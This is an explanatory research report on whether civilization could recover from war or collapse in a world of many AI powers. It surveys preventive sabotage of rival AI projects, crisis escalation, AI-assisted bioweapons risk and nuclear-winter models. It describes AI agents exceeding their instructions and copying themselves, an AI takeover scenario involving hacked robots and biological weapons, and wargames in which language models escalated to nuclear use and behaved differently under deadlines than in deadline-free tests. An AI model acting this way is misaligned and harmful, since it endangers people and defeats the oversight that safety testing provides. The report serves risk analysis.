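# Could civilization recover from a war or collapse among many AI powers?

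## The question, its terms and the steps of an answer

In a multipolar (or diffuse) AI world, several or many independent actors, such as states, companies and armed groups, hold advanced AI and none can dominate the rest. In a unipolar (or concentrated) AI world, one state, company or coalition controls the leading AI and can overrule all others. People who think about the future of AI disagree about which world is more dangerous, partly because they disagree about what would be left after things went wrong.

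The characteristic danger of a multipolar world is disorderly conflict, in which many actors wage war, commit sabotage or release weapons, and no one controls events or can reliably stop them. Such a conflict could cause a collapse, meaning a large and lasting loss of the institutions, industry and supply systems that civilization now depends on. In a unipolar world the danger is lock-in, a situation that is practically impossible to reverse, such as a dictatorship that AI helps to enforce. Some people would rather risk chaos, reasoning that wars end and survivors can rebuild and choose again, while a dictatorship backed by AI might never end. Their opponents reply that chaos can kill everyone, and that any survivors may end up under a tyrant anyway.

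The preference for chaos rests on option value, the worth of keeping a choice open so that people can make it later with better knowledge. An existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, destroys option value. A permanent dictatorship could be such a catastrophe, while a war that killed half of humanity might not be if the other half recovered. Someone could therefore think the war terrible and still prefer it to the dictatorship. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the survivors would be to get another chance to choose.

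### What people fear in each world

Ramez Naam, in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, contrasts a "Singleton" world with a "Plural" one. In the Singleton world, safety depends on the design of one extremely powerful system and on the most trustworthy people being the first to build it. In the Plural world, it depends on broad access to many systems, so that no one's power goes unchecked. Naam expects accidents and malicious use in the Plural world but still prefers it. He argues that over-concentrated power caused some of the greatest catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. One of his readers objected that a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons would be plural too. The objection has some force, because Naam takes reassurance from technologies like the printing press and the internet, which no small group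 could have used to kill everyone.

The essay *All Watched Over* (2026), by an AI safety researcher, makes the more political argument that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, including the AI itself, however good its character. It attributes the United States' 250 years of success to checks and balances rather than to saintly presidents. It closes by warning against concentrating power now in the hope of sharing it out later. Bloody revolutions often lead to authoritarian regimes, it argues, and centralized means may likewise never lead back to a decentralized future. This comparison also counts against optimism about collapse, because if violent upheaval tends to produce authoritarian regimes, a war among AI powers could do the same.

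A personal essay, *AI Priesthood vs AI Pluralism*, makes the plainest case that spreading power keeps errors correctable. It starts from the premise that no one knows how fast AI will develop, what behaviour will emerge from it or what it will do to society. It argues that, under this much uncertainty, a single moral worldview that becomes fixed in global infrastructure is itself a risk, and that people manage better through "diversity and error correction". *Resilience via Fragmented Power* adds that a catastrophe doesn't require malice, since a mistake by someone whose power has worldwide effects can cause one. It argues that dispersed power is slower and more expensive but keeps mistakes local. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists further weaknesses of a single controller: competition for the position favours the ruthless, attackers have only one target, and one organisation will probably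 spend less than many would on testing whether its AI is deceiving it.

These points support the view that ordinary errors are easier to correct when power is spread out, but they don't yet show that a collapse is the same kind of error. Correcting an error requires people who are alive, understand what went wrong and are free to act on it. Neither Naam nor *All Watched Over* claims that a great war would be tolerable because survivors could start again, and that claim would need separate evidence.

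On the other side, *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) argues that the danger may lie in what nature makes possible. There may be "recipes for ruin", technologies so cheap and easy to make that a small group could end humanity with them, and very capable AI might find them ten or a hundred times faster than people would. Nielsen treats the world's vulnerability as a matter of degree. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not extinguish the species. By 1960 they plausibly could, by using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. By 2026, in his view, bioengineering had put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. If the trend continues, many independent holders of advanced AI could each do irreparable harm, and the argument from second chances fails at its first step. Nielsen admits that informed people have very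 different intuitions about this, and he offers his curves of rising danger as heuristics, not rigorous models.

Several writers see costs on both sides. *AI Centralization and the One Ring* is a deliberately one-sided warning against a single AI project gaining a decisive lead, yet it grants that decentralized development may make high safety standards harder to coordinate. *The value of moral diversity*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that more value systems among the powerful allow moral trade and probably better reflection, but also make conflict more likely. On these considerations alone, it puts the best number of powerholders at roughly ten thousand to a million.

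A multipolar world may also not stay multipolar. According to *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, once AI has automated most of the work of improving AI, the leader's advantage can only grow until it becomes decisive. *The Polarity Problem* starts from a related idea, that one system will dominate if it gathers power quickly compared with the time before a second such system arises, but calls this too vague to determine the odds. If the leader's advantage does grow this way, diffusion may be an early stage of dictatorship rather than an alternative to it.

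### A forecast with a war in it

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a LessWrong forum post, tries to put numbers on these outcomes. It predicts that AI will upset the balance among nuclear-armed states so badly that the present situation cannot last, and it describes three possible outcomes. In the unipolar outcome, one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to disable other countries' militaries, including their nuclear arsenals, with minimal retaliation. In the multipolar outcome, no nation has such an advantage, at least until the end of the century. The third outcome is existential catastrophe, in which humanity is destroyed or disempowered.

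The author guesses that the leading AI project will try for the unipolar outcome with probability 2/3 and for the multipolar one with probability 1/3. The author gives the unipolar attempt a 1/4 chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, mostly because secrecy and haste displace safety work, and gives the multipolar attempt a 3/4 chance. Together, these guesses imply about a 17% chance of a unipolar world (2/3 × 1/4), 25% of a multipolar one (1/3 × 3/4) and 58% of existential catastrophe. These estimates are one person's judgments, not based on a model or data. A commenter complained that the post assumes a decisive advantage arrives before AI becomes a threat to everyone. The author answered that the most likely course, at 58%, is that AI takes over while nations are still trying to beat each other.

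The figure of three in four supports diffusion less than it seems to, because the author uses the word "multipolar" broadly. In one of the illustrative stories, the nuclear powers move all frontier AI development into a single data centre complex and build a superintelligence that jointly serves their administrations. A coalition that controls the leading AI and can overrule all others is unipolar in the sense defined above. So we can infer little from the estimate about a world of loose rivals with no treaty between them, where disorderly conflict is most likely to start.

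The post treats nuclear war as a delay. Such a war might set civilization back decades or centuries, "but we'd eventually probably land back at a similar fork". After a commenter pointed out that a global nuclear war is not an existential catastrophe, the author agreed and moved the discussion of it to the part on timelines. The post gives no argument for the "probably". If it is right, and the odds at the second fork are the same as at the first, then the war would have killed many people and left the survivors with another 42% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. That is much less than the phrase "survivors can choose again" suggests.

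### What "recovery" could mean

Returning to a similar fork is only one kind of recovery. People who ask whether civilization would recover may be thinking of its population, its technology, working institutions such as courts and elections, or the freedom to choose a different course. A society can lose or regain one of these without the others. A pandemic that spared every factory might leave a country with most of its technology and half its people. A farming population could grow back to billions without ever rebuilding a power grid. A military government might restore the grid, the laboratories and the data centres within a lifetime and never hold an election. Whether civilization had recovered there would depend on which kind of recovery was meant.

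In this report, recovery means regaining roughly today's level of technology. This sense of the word is the easiest to check, and a society that recovered in this sense could again build advanced AI and face its dangers. Recovery does not imply good government or good values. We use a separate term, course correction, for a later society's ability to notice that it is on a bad path and change it, which requires separate evidence.

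*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) draws a similar line more formally. The paper is a failure-mode analysis: it traces how a disaster could spread and which barriers would have to fail, but does not estimate how likely any of this is. It describes humanity's condition along three dimensions, which are biological survival, civilizational capacity and meaningful human agency, meaning people's practical ability to shape and revise the arrangements they live under. The permanent endpoints of these dimensions are extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, respectively, and the paper defines an existential catastrophe as reaching at least one of them.

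Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how long a collapse lasts from whether anyone can reverse it. A society could remain poor and disorganised for centuries and still be able to rebuild, so failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims that a collapse is permanent needs to explain what would keep preventing recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that two catastrophes with comparable losses can lead to very different futures if one leaves knowledge and coordination intact and the other destroys them for good. Whether survivors would rebuild therefore depends on more than the death toll.

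The other distinction is between recovering from a collapse and avoiding permanent disempowerment, since a society can do the first without the second. For example, one faction might come through a war with its AI systems running, and the survivors might depend on those systems for food and medicine. Two generations later, industry might be back, but the people who rebuilt it would have had no say in how, and would have no realistic way of getting one. This would be a success by the technological measure. But some people prefer chaos to dictatorship because chaos leaves the future open, and this is the outcome they hoped to avoid.

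### The chain of questions

The claim that survivors could choose again thus contains four claims, and each depends on the one before. Humanity has to survive the catastrophe. The survivors or their descendants have to regain their technology. They then have to live through the arrival of advanced AI, which William MacAskill and others expect to be dangerous the second time as well. Finally, they have to be free to set their own course. Four letters stand for these chances.

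| Symbol | The chance of | Given that |
|---|---|---|
| e | human extinction | the catastrophe has happened |
| r | recovery of roughly today's technology | humanity has survived |
| x | existential catastrophe from advanced AI | technology has recovered |
| c | a free choice of course | people have survived advanced AI as well |

Since e and x are chances of something bad, they enter the calculation as 1 − e and 1 − x. The chance of an open future after the catastrophe is

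(1 − e) × r × (1 − x) × c

The product shrinks quickly. If each of the four factors were 80%, which sounds encouraging at every step, the result would be about 41%.

The "given that" column is meant to prevent readers from multiplying chances that were estimated separately. Sienicki and Sienicki define a separate chance of avoiding each endpoint after a catastrophe, and they warn that multiplying these chances is generally wrong because the endpoints overlap and share causes. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding extinction and, judged separately, an 80% chance of getting its technology back. Multiplying gives 72%, but the 20% of cases without recovery already include the 10% in which everybody died, so the chance of both survival and recovery is 80%. In the chain, r counts only futures with survivors, so it is 80/90, or about 89%, and multiplying it by 90% gives the correct 80%.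 The factors don't have to be independent, as long as whoever estimates each one assumes that the earlier steps went well.

Any value for r needs a time limit or an explicit "ever", because a 50% chance of recovery within two centuries is compatible with near certainty over ten thousand years. The term c covers any loss of freedom that still holds at the end of the chain, whenever it began. The faction that kept its AI running through the war therefore lowers c, even though it took control long before the factories reopened. A free and contented society that never advanced beyond plough farming would count as a failure of r, on the view that it had permanently lost most of what humanity could have become. Sienicki and Sienicki use a more lenient standard, which requires enough capacity for a viable human future but not today's technologies.

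The chain begins after the catastrophe, so it is not enough to judge whether a multipolar world is a better choice than a unipolar one. Many powers might hold advanced AI for centuries without a great war, and they might also gradually lose control of their future without one. To count both routes, Sienicki and Sienicki multiply the chance of the catastrophe by the chance that it ends in one of the permanent endpoints, then add the chance of reaching such an endpoint without it. If, to use invented figures, a multipolar world had a 20% chance of catastrophe and the chain came to 40%, the open future would be lost through catastrophe in 12% of cases (60% of 20%), and losses without catastrophe would add to that. A unipolar world needs the same calculation, including some chance that its rulers are overthrown or step down.

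They also caution against comparing the conditional figures alone. A policy that prevented most small wars would leave large ones as a greater share of the remaining catastrophes, so the average chance of recovery after a catastrophe would fall even though the world had become safer. Quoting a single recovery rate for "war among AI powers" would mislead in a similar way, because a war that kills one person in a hundred and a war that spares only one in a hundred would have different probabilities at each step of the chain, starting with the first.

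## Specifying the catastrophe: how many AI powers could come to war or collapse

"Chaos" is too vague to judge because it could mean a month of cyberattacks and blackouts, a nuclear war, or a plague that reached every continent. Putting numbers into the chain requires knowing at least five things about the catastrophe: what share of humanity it killed, how much industry it destroyed, whether it damaged the climate, which regions it spared, and whether hostile weapons or AI systems were still operating when it ended.

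The share of the population killed determines how many people and rare skills remain. Survivors have to replace lost industry with whatever tools they have left. A damaged climate can ruin harvests for years, even in countries that were never bombed. Spared regions may matter most, because a single intact industrial country could send engineers and spare parts to the rest. If the same number of deaths were spread evenly, there might be no country left that could build a power grid. If hostile weapons or AI systems keep operating, the war hasn't ended, and they may attack anything the survivors rebuild.

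These features depend on how the catastrophe comes about. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that every step from a first failure to a permanent loss needs its own evidence, because proving that AI can cause severe disruption doesn't prove that the disruption would spread or that nobody could stop it. The same standard applies to the four routes below, which start from a preventive strike, an accelerating crisis, a biological attack and a loss of control over AI.

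### A preventive strike on a rival's AI project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, set out the logic of preventive strikes. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other's retaliation would destroy it.

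Suppose one state tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, before anyone else. If it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, including its rivals. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate them. Either way, the rivals have reason to disable the project before it finishes. Every state can foresee this, so in theory none will try, which leaves them in a stalemate. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers are already in this position, and they call the plan they build on it the "Multipolar Strategy". But the threat to disable such a project, which is meant to stop any one power from dominating, could also start a war.

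Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalating series of possible attacks. Spies first read the communications of the rival's AI developers. Insiders or hackers then quietly corrupt the training data or make chips fail, so that the finished AI performs worse than expected. If that isn't enough, the attackers openly disrupt the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb it, and finally widen the conflict to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary because sabotage is relatively easy. They also think defence is impractical, because no one can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long.

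Most steps on this ladder would kill few people, especially if states put their data centres far from cities, as the plan recommends, but the danger lies in retaliation. Governments and intellectuals have considered preventive attacks before. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes to stop the rise of the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. But advanced AI might locate nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence work, and a nuclear power that expected to lose its ability to retaliate would have a reason to act before that happened.

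Critics doubt that the stalemate would hold. In April 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *Refining MAIM: Identifying Changes Required to Meet Conditions for Deterrence* (cited in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025). As its title indicates, this critique holds that the plan needs changes to meet the conditions for deterrence.

Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as useful cover for sabotage. But a government whose project failed might then blame a rival that had done nothing, and a saboteur who stayed hidden would deter nobody. There is also no obvious point at which a commercial data centre becomes a bid for dominance. Finally, their plan expects an attack if *any* rival finds a project unacceptably risky, so with ten AI powers, the most frightened of the other nine could decide when the attack came.

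Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge much of this danger. They warn that states could misread an act of sabotage, that mere rumours of a fortified data centre could cause alarm, and that an American crash programme to build superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation. Their remedies include an escalation ladder that all sides understand and inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary ones, both of which would require rivals to cooperate. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (June 2026) described two "barely controlled" AI races, one among companies and one between the superpowers, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement between the United States and China.

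### A crisis that moves too fast

A war could also begin over something unrelated to AI, such as a disputed island, and escalate because of AI. Governments on both sides use AI to interpret intelligence and draft military options. Each has less time to check the AI's work because the other is also moving faster. Commanders hand more of the defence to autonomous weapons, since a force without them would lose. Then a technical fault or a misread manoeuvre triggers a response before the leaders have spoken to each other.

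Human control over the final decision would help only partly, because a president might be choosing from a list of options that a language model wrote. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will remain in control of nuclear use, but that AI may still shape the assessments and options that reach those humans.

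In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models would behave in such a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was unintended.

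Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, went off in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one player threatened a strategic nuclear attack, which would strike the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

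In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was passive and lost every match against the other models, but when the scenario set a deadline and defeat approached, it escalated sharply and won 75% of the time. A safety test without a deadline would have made it look harmless.

Still, we can't infer from these results how often governments would use nuclear weapons. The game gave territory to whichever side escalated further, in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding would usually have meant losing territory, so it isn't surprising that no model did it. The instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Payne warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which makes their effect hard to isolate. Real leaders also have advisers, allies and families, and they can be afraid.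 Payne suggests that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and that language models may lack it. He also raises the possibility that the human taboo on nuclear use looks strong only because no great-power crisis has yet been severe enough to break it.

The much larger test by Jensen and colleagues had less alarming results. They asked eight models from American and Chinese developers to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios that specialists had written, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, although it recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22%, depending on the model. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. Models chose a nuclear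 threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. An average game had about 16 turns and therefore about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one use, so a small risk in each decision can become a large one over a long crisis. Payne's 95% is still far higher, and his scoring rules and the presence of an opponent who hits back probably explain much of the gap.

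Jensen and colleagues tested models on single multiple-choice questions and had no human answers for comparison, so their results can't show whether AI advice would make a government more or less warlike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that the language used also affects results, with some models recommending a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. Earlier simulations also found escalation, but in models that are now long out of date. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 simulation in which all five models tested, including GPT-4, escalated. It adds that no method yet exists for verifying that an advanced model won't make catastrophic military decisions. These findings are good reason to distrust AI advice in a nuclear crisis, but they aren't a sound basis for estimating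 the probability of war.

### Mass-casualty biology in many hands

Pathogens can reproduce, so a small release can grow into a worldwide disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues add that attackers have the advantage, because a new disease can spread long before anyone develops a vaccine or cure. This route begins when someone who wants to cause mass death gains access to a capable AI system and uses it to plan an attack. The attacker must then obtain materials, make the pathogen, keep it stable and release it. In a world of many AI powers, no one may be able to keep dangerous systems away from every such person, and a government that is attacked may respond with its own biological weapons.

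Successful biological attacks have been extremely rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the researcher David Manheim, who points out that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and the few who do rarely have the expertise for a biological attack. The fear is that AI will supply that expertise. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people".

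AI already helps beginners a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

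Laboratory work has turned out differently. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Of the participants, 77 could use the internet and the leading language models, with the developers' safety filters off, and the other 76 could use only the internet.

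Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This was the trial's primary outcome, and the difference was far from statistically significant. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the procedures. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference.

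This trial's null result is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They say the trial shouldn't be used as a worst-case estimate, and developers have since released much stronger models. However, the trial gave participants the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

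The participants' difficulties came partly from the models' wrong answers. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times, in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The research groups SecureBio and RAND analyzed the chat transcripts and similarly concluded that lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only barrier, according to Homeland Security Newswire. This matters for forecasting because better models could eliminate wrong answers sooner than they could teach a beginner manual skill. The need for manual skill may also decrease. Semafor, in *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*, reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory.

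Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that an attack is unlikely to succeed because it requires many steps. If an attack needs seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the whole attempt succeeds less than 1% of the time, and help with one or two steps changes little. That is a good reason to doubt that any particular amateur will succeed, but it is less reassuring if AI helps with every step or many people try. Increasing all seven chances from 50% to 70% would raise the total to about 8%. Even at the original odds, a hundred independent attempts would have a better than even chance of producing at least one success. Nobody knows the real odds or how many people would try, so these calculations are not predictions.

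Evidence about novices also leaves out the most dangerous actors in this route, states and well-funded groups that already employ experts. There is even less evidence about AI acting alone. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says that no public evidence shows an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself.

### Runaway AI and ruined infrastructure

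A collapse could also begin without any government deciding to fight. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how companies and armies might hand one decision after another to AI because those that refused would fall behind. Eventually electricity, transport and finance would depend on systems that nobody could switch off without enormous harm. Someone might then release a capable AI agent without safeguards, or an agent might exceed its instructions, copy itself to other computers and attack systems that people need to survive.

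Some of that damage would last. Burned-out power grid transformers can take years to replace, and much of the software that runs water and electricity systems has old flaws that operators can't quickly fix. Sienicki and Sienicki add that many essential institutions may fail together if they rely on the same AI models. A world with many AI powers might have fewer shared weaknesses, but only if those powers built different systems instead of all running copies of the same few.

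In 2026, several AI developers reported that their agents had acted without authorization, in some cases against other organizations' computers. These incidents make the early steps of this route much less speculative, but they aren't evidence for the later steps, in which damage spreads across a continent faster than crews can repair it.

An AI might also try to take over and fail. In the simplest takeover that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, an AI hacks robots, uses them to release biological weapons, and rebuilds infrastructure under its own control once people can no longer resist. If several powers have advanced AI, their systems might stop such an attempt halfway. Humanity would stay free but might have lost many people and much of its industry, and parts of the hostile system might survive.

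Such an attack could easily set off one of the other routes. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-assisted cyberattacks may be hard to trace, which raises the risk of escalation between great powers. For example, if an American power grid failed during a dispute with China, the US government might mistake a runaway agent's attack for China's first attack in a war.

### Three example cases

The three cases below represent very different degrees of destruction. Their percentages are illustrations, not forecasts, and don't come from a model of any of the four routes.

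**Case A** is a short war between great powers that kills about 1% of humanity, or roughly 80 million people, and leaves most states standing. It might begin with a strike on a data centre or a crisis that escalates too fast, and end because the leaders stop it.

**Case B** is a large nuclear war followed by nuclear winter, years of cold and dark caused by soot from burning cities. It kills about 60% of humanity, nearly five billion people, mostly through hunger. It could begin as Case A does, with leaders who fail to stop.

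**Case C** is a war in which several sides release engineered pathogens, killing about 99% of humanity. About 80 million scattered people survive. A town of 50,000 would have about 500 people left, perhaps none of them a doctor or electrician.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share killed | About 1% | About 60% | About 99% |
| Industry | Damaged in the warring countries | Destroyed across much of the industrial world | Mostly undamaged, but almost without workers |
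| Climate | Little changed | Years of cold and failed harvests | Little changed |
| Regions spared | Most of the world | Some escape the bombs, but few escape the cold | A few isolated places at most |
| Weapons still active | None | None | Pathogens may still be spreading |

The percentages cover deaths during the war and the first few years after it, and e is the chance that all the survivors then die. In their basic form, all three cases assume that no hostile AI is still operating. Adding one would make each case worse.

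The cases also differ in how much has to go wrong first. Case A requires little that is new, because great powers have fought wars before. Case C requires several actors to complete every step that Olvera describes, and then to use weapons that could also kill their own people. Someone who thinks this is nearly impossible can give Case C very little weight when comparing a multipolar world with a unipolar one, and still ask what would happen to the survivors if it occurred.

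## Counting the immediate deaths

Weapons cause the first deaths in a great war. Hunger, disease and the loss of electricity, clean water and trade then kill people who may have been nowhere near the fighting. These causes can kill far more people than the weapons did.

Each cause of death should be applied only to the people still alive when it strikes. Suppose weapons kill 5% of humanity, famine kills half of those who remain, and disease kills a tenth of those left after the famine. Then about 43% of humanity survives (0.95 × 0.5 × 0.9) and about 57% dies. Adding the three percentages would give 65%, which is too high because it counts some people more than once.

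### From burning cities to famine

Soot from burning cities causes nuclear winter. If the fires in a bombed city merge into a firestorm, a column of hot air can carry soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. Sunlight heats the dark soot, which makes it rise further and stay up for years. Winds spread it around the world, less sunlight reaches the ground, and harvests fail even in countries that were not attacked.

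A team led from Rutgers University modeled this whole chain in 2022. They put six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, into a climate model. They fed the resulting temperatures, rain and sunlight into a model of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and the ocean changes into a model of fisheries. Then they calculated how many people each country could feed in the second year after the war. Five of the scenarios are wars between India and Pakistan. The largest is a war between Russia and the United States with its allies, which also includes attacks on China.

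| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Killed directly | Without food by end of year 2 | Share without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
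| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The shares are percentages of the 6.7 billion people in the countries studied, as of 2010. In every scenario, hunger threatens at least nine times as many people as the weapons kill. With 150 million tonnes of soot, the air over farmland cools by almost 15°C at the worst point, and crop calories fall by around 90% three to four years after the war. Even in the smallest scenario, crop calories fall by 7%, more than any drop recorded since 1961. Fish can't make up the loss, because wild sea fish supply only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

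These figures depend heavily on what people do. The researchers assumed that countries stop trading food and use up their stores in the first year. In the version shown in the table, people eat half of the grain that would have gone to livestock. Each government gives as many people as possible the minimum they need, 1,911 kilocalories a day, and everyone else gets nothing. They also found that if trade stopped without a war or soot, about 5% of people would lack food, which is more than in the 5-million-tonne scenario, where people eat some of the animals' grain.

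The model leaves out two responses that would lower the death toll, switching to hardier crops and growing food without sunlight. It also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertilizer, radioactive contamination and damage from ultraviolet light, all of which would raise it. The model divides up the food without first subtracting the people killed by the bombs, so adding the two columns of deaths would count some people twice.

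The study's best-known claim about a regional war, that more than two billion people could die, comes from the scenarios with 100-kiloton weapons. India may not have weapons that powerful, since its most powerful test had a yield of around 50 kilotons.

### How much soot, and how high it would rise

The main scientific dispute is whether soot from the fires would reach high altitude. The two sides mostly agree about what it would do there. Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated the smallest of these wars at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but almost all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather soon removes it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. When the researchers instead placed 5 million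 tonnes directly in the upper troposphere, the layer just below the stratosphere, they got roughly the same cooling as earlier studies.

*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) attributes the disagreement to how the groups treat the soot and what kind of fire they expect. Critics say that Los Alamos chose conditions unfavourable to a firestorm. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Los Alamos target was a country club district of Atlanta with an estimated 0.14 grams of fuel per square centimetre, and that the whole simulated area averaged about 0.9 grams. Evidence from the Second World War suggests that firestorms can form when there are more than 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre. The air in the Los Alamos simulation was also dry. Redfern and colleagues ran 16 fire simulations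 and found that moisture lifted the smoke more than any other condition did, because water vapour releases heat as it condenses into cloud. Stronger winds kept the smoke lower.

The Los Alamos team responded in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019). They ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel and agreed that the effect of clouds needs more research. They also accepted that their simulated fire had not become a firestorm, but argued that firestorms are unlikely in the dense cities of India and Pakistan because most of the buildings are concrete. They added that they had assumed all the burned fuel became soot, which overstates the amount of soot. Redfern and colleagues' simulations also have weaknesses, because they modeled burning logging debris instead of a city and did not let rain remove any of the smoke.

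A second weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, found that the climate effect depends on how much fuel burns and how the fires behave. In Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues' *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), fires that burned 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre had no effect on the average global climate. When 100 simultaneous fires burned 16 grams per square centimetre and behaved like large historical firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies. A shorter winter would help survivors recover, but it might not greatly reduce the famine, because most people would run out of food in the second year.

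Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, attributes the dispute partly to institutional interests. University scientists tend to find severe cooling, while weapons laboratories, which benefit from an aggressive nuclear posture, tend to play it down. The Livermore results fit this explanation poorly, because Livermore is a weapons laboratory and found serious cooling once it assumed enough fuel. We also can't infer how much of Delhi or Moscow would burn from who employs a scientist.

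Researchers also disagree about how long the soot would last. In *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025) simulated 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot with a Canadian climate model that nobody had used for this purpose before. They found years of cooling, but more than two-thirds of the soot disappeared within the first year, and some land briefly warmed in the first summer. In the paper's public referee comments, Alan Robock, a leading nuclear-winter researcher, asked why the soot vanished so much faster than in earlier work. The other referee objected that the team had run the model only three times for most of the soot amounts.

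A National Academies committee reviewed the whole field at the request of the US Congress in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own, excluded radioactive fallout and gave no death toll. It concluded that a nuclear war could severely disrupt the climate, farming and trade, but found too little evidence to say how severely for any particular war. Uncertainty builds up at each step from the fires to the human response, and the committee thought it was greatest in the first step, the fires and their smoke, and the last, how people would respond.

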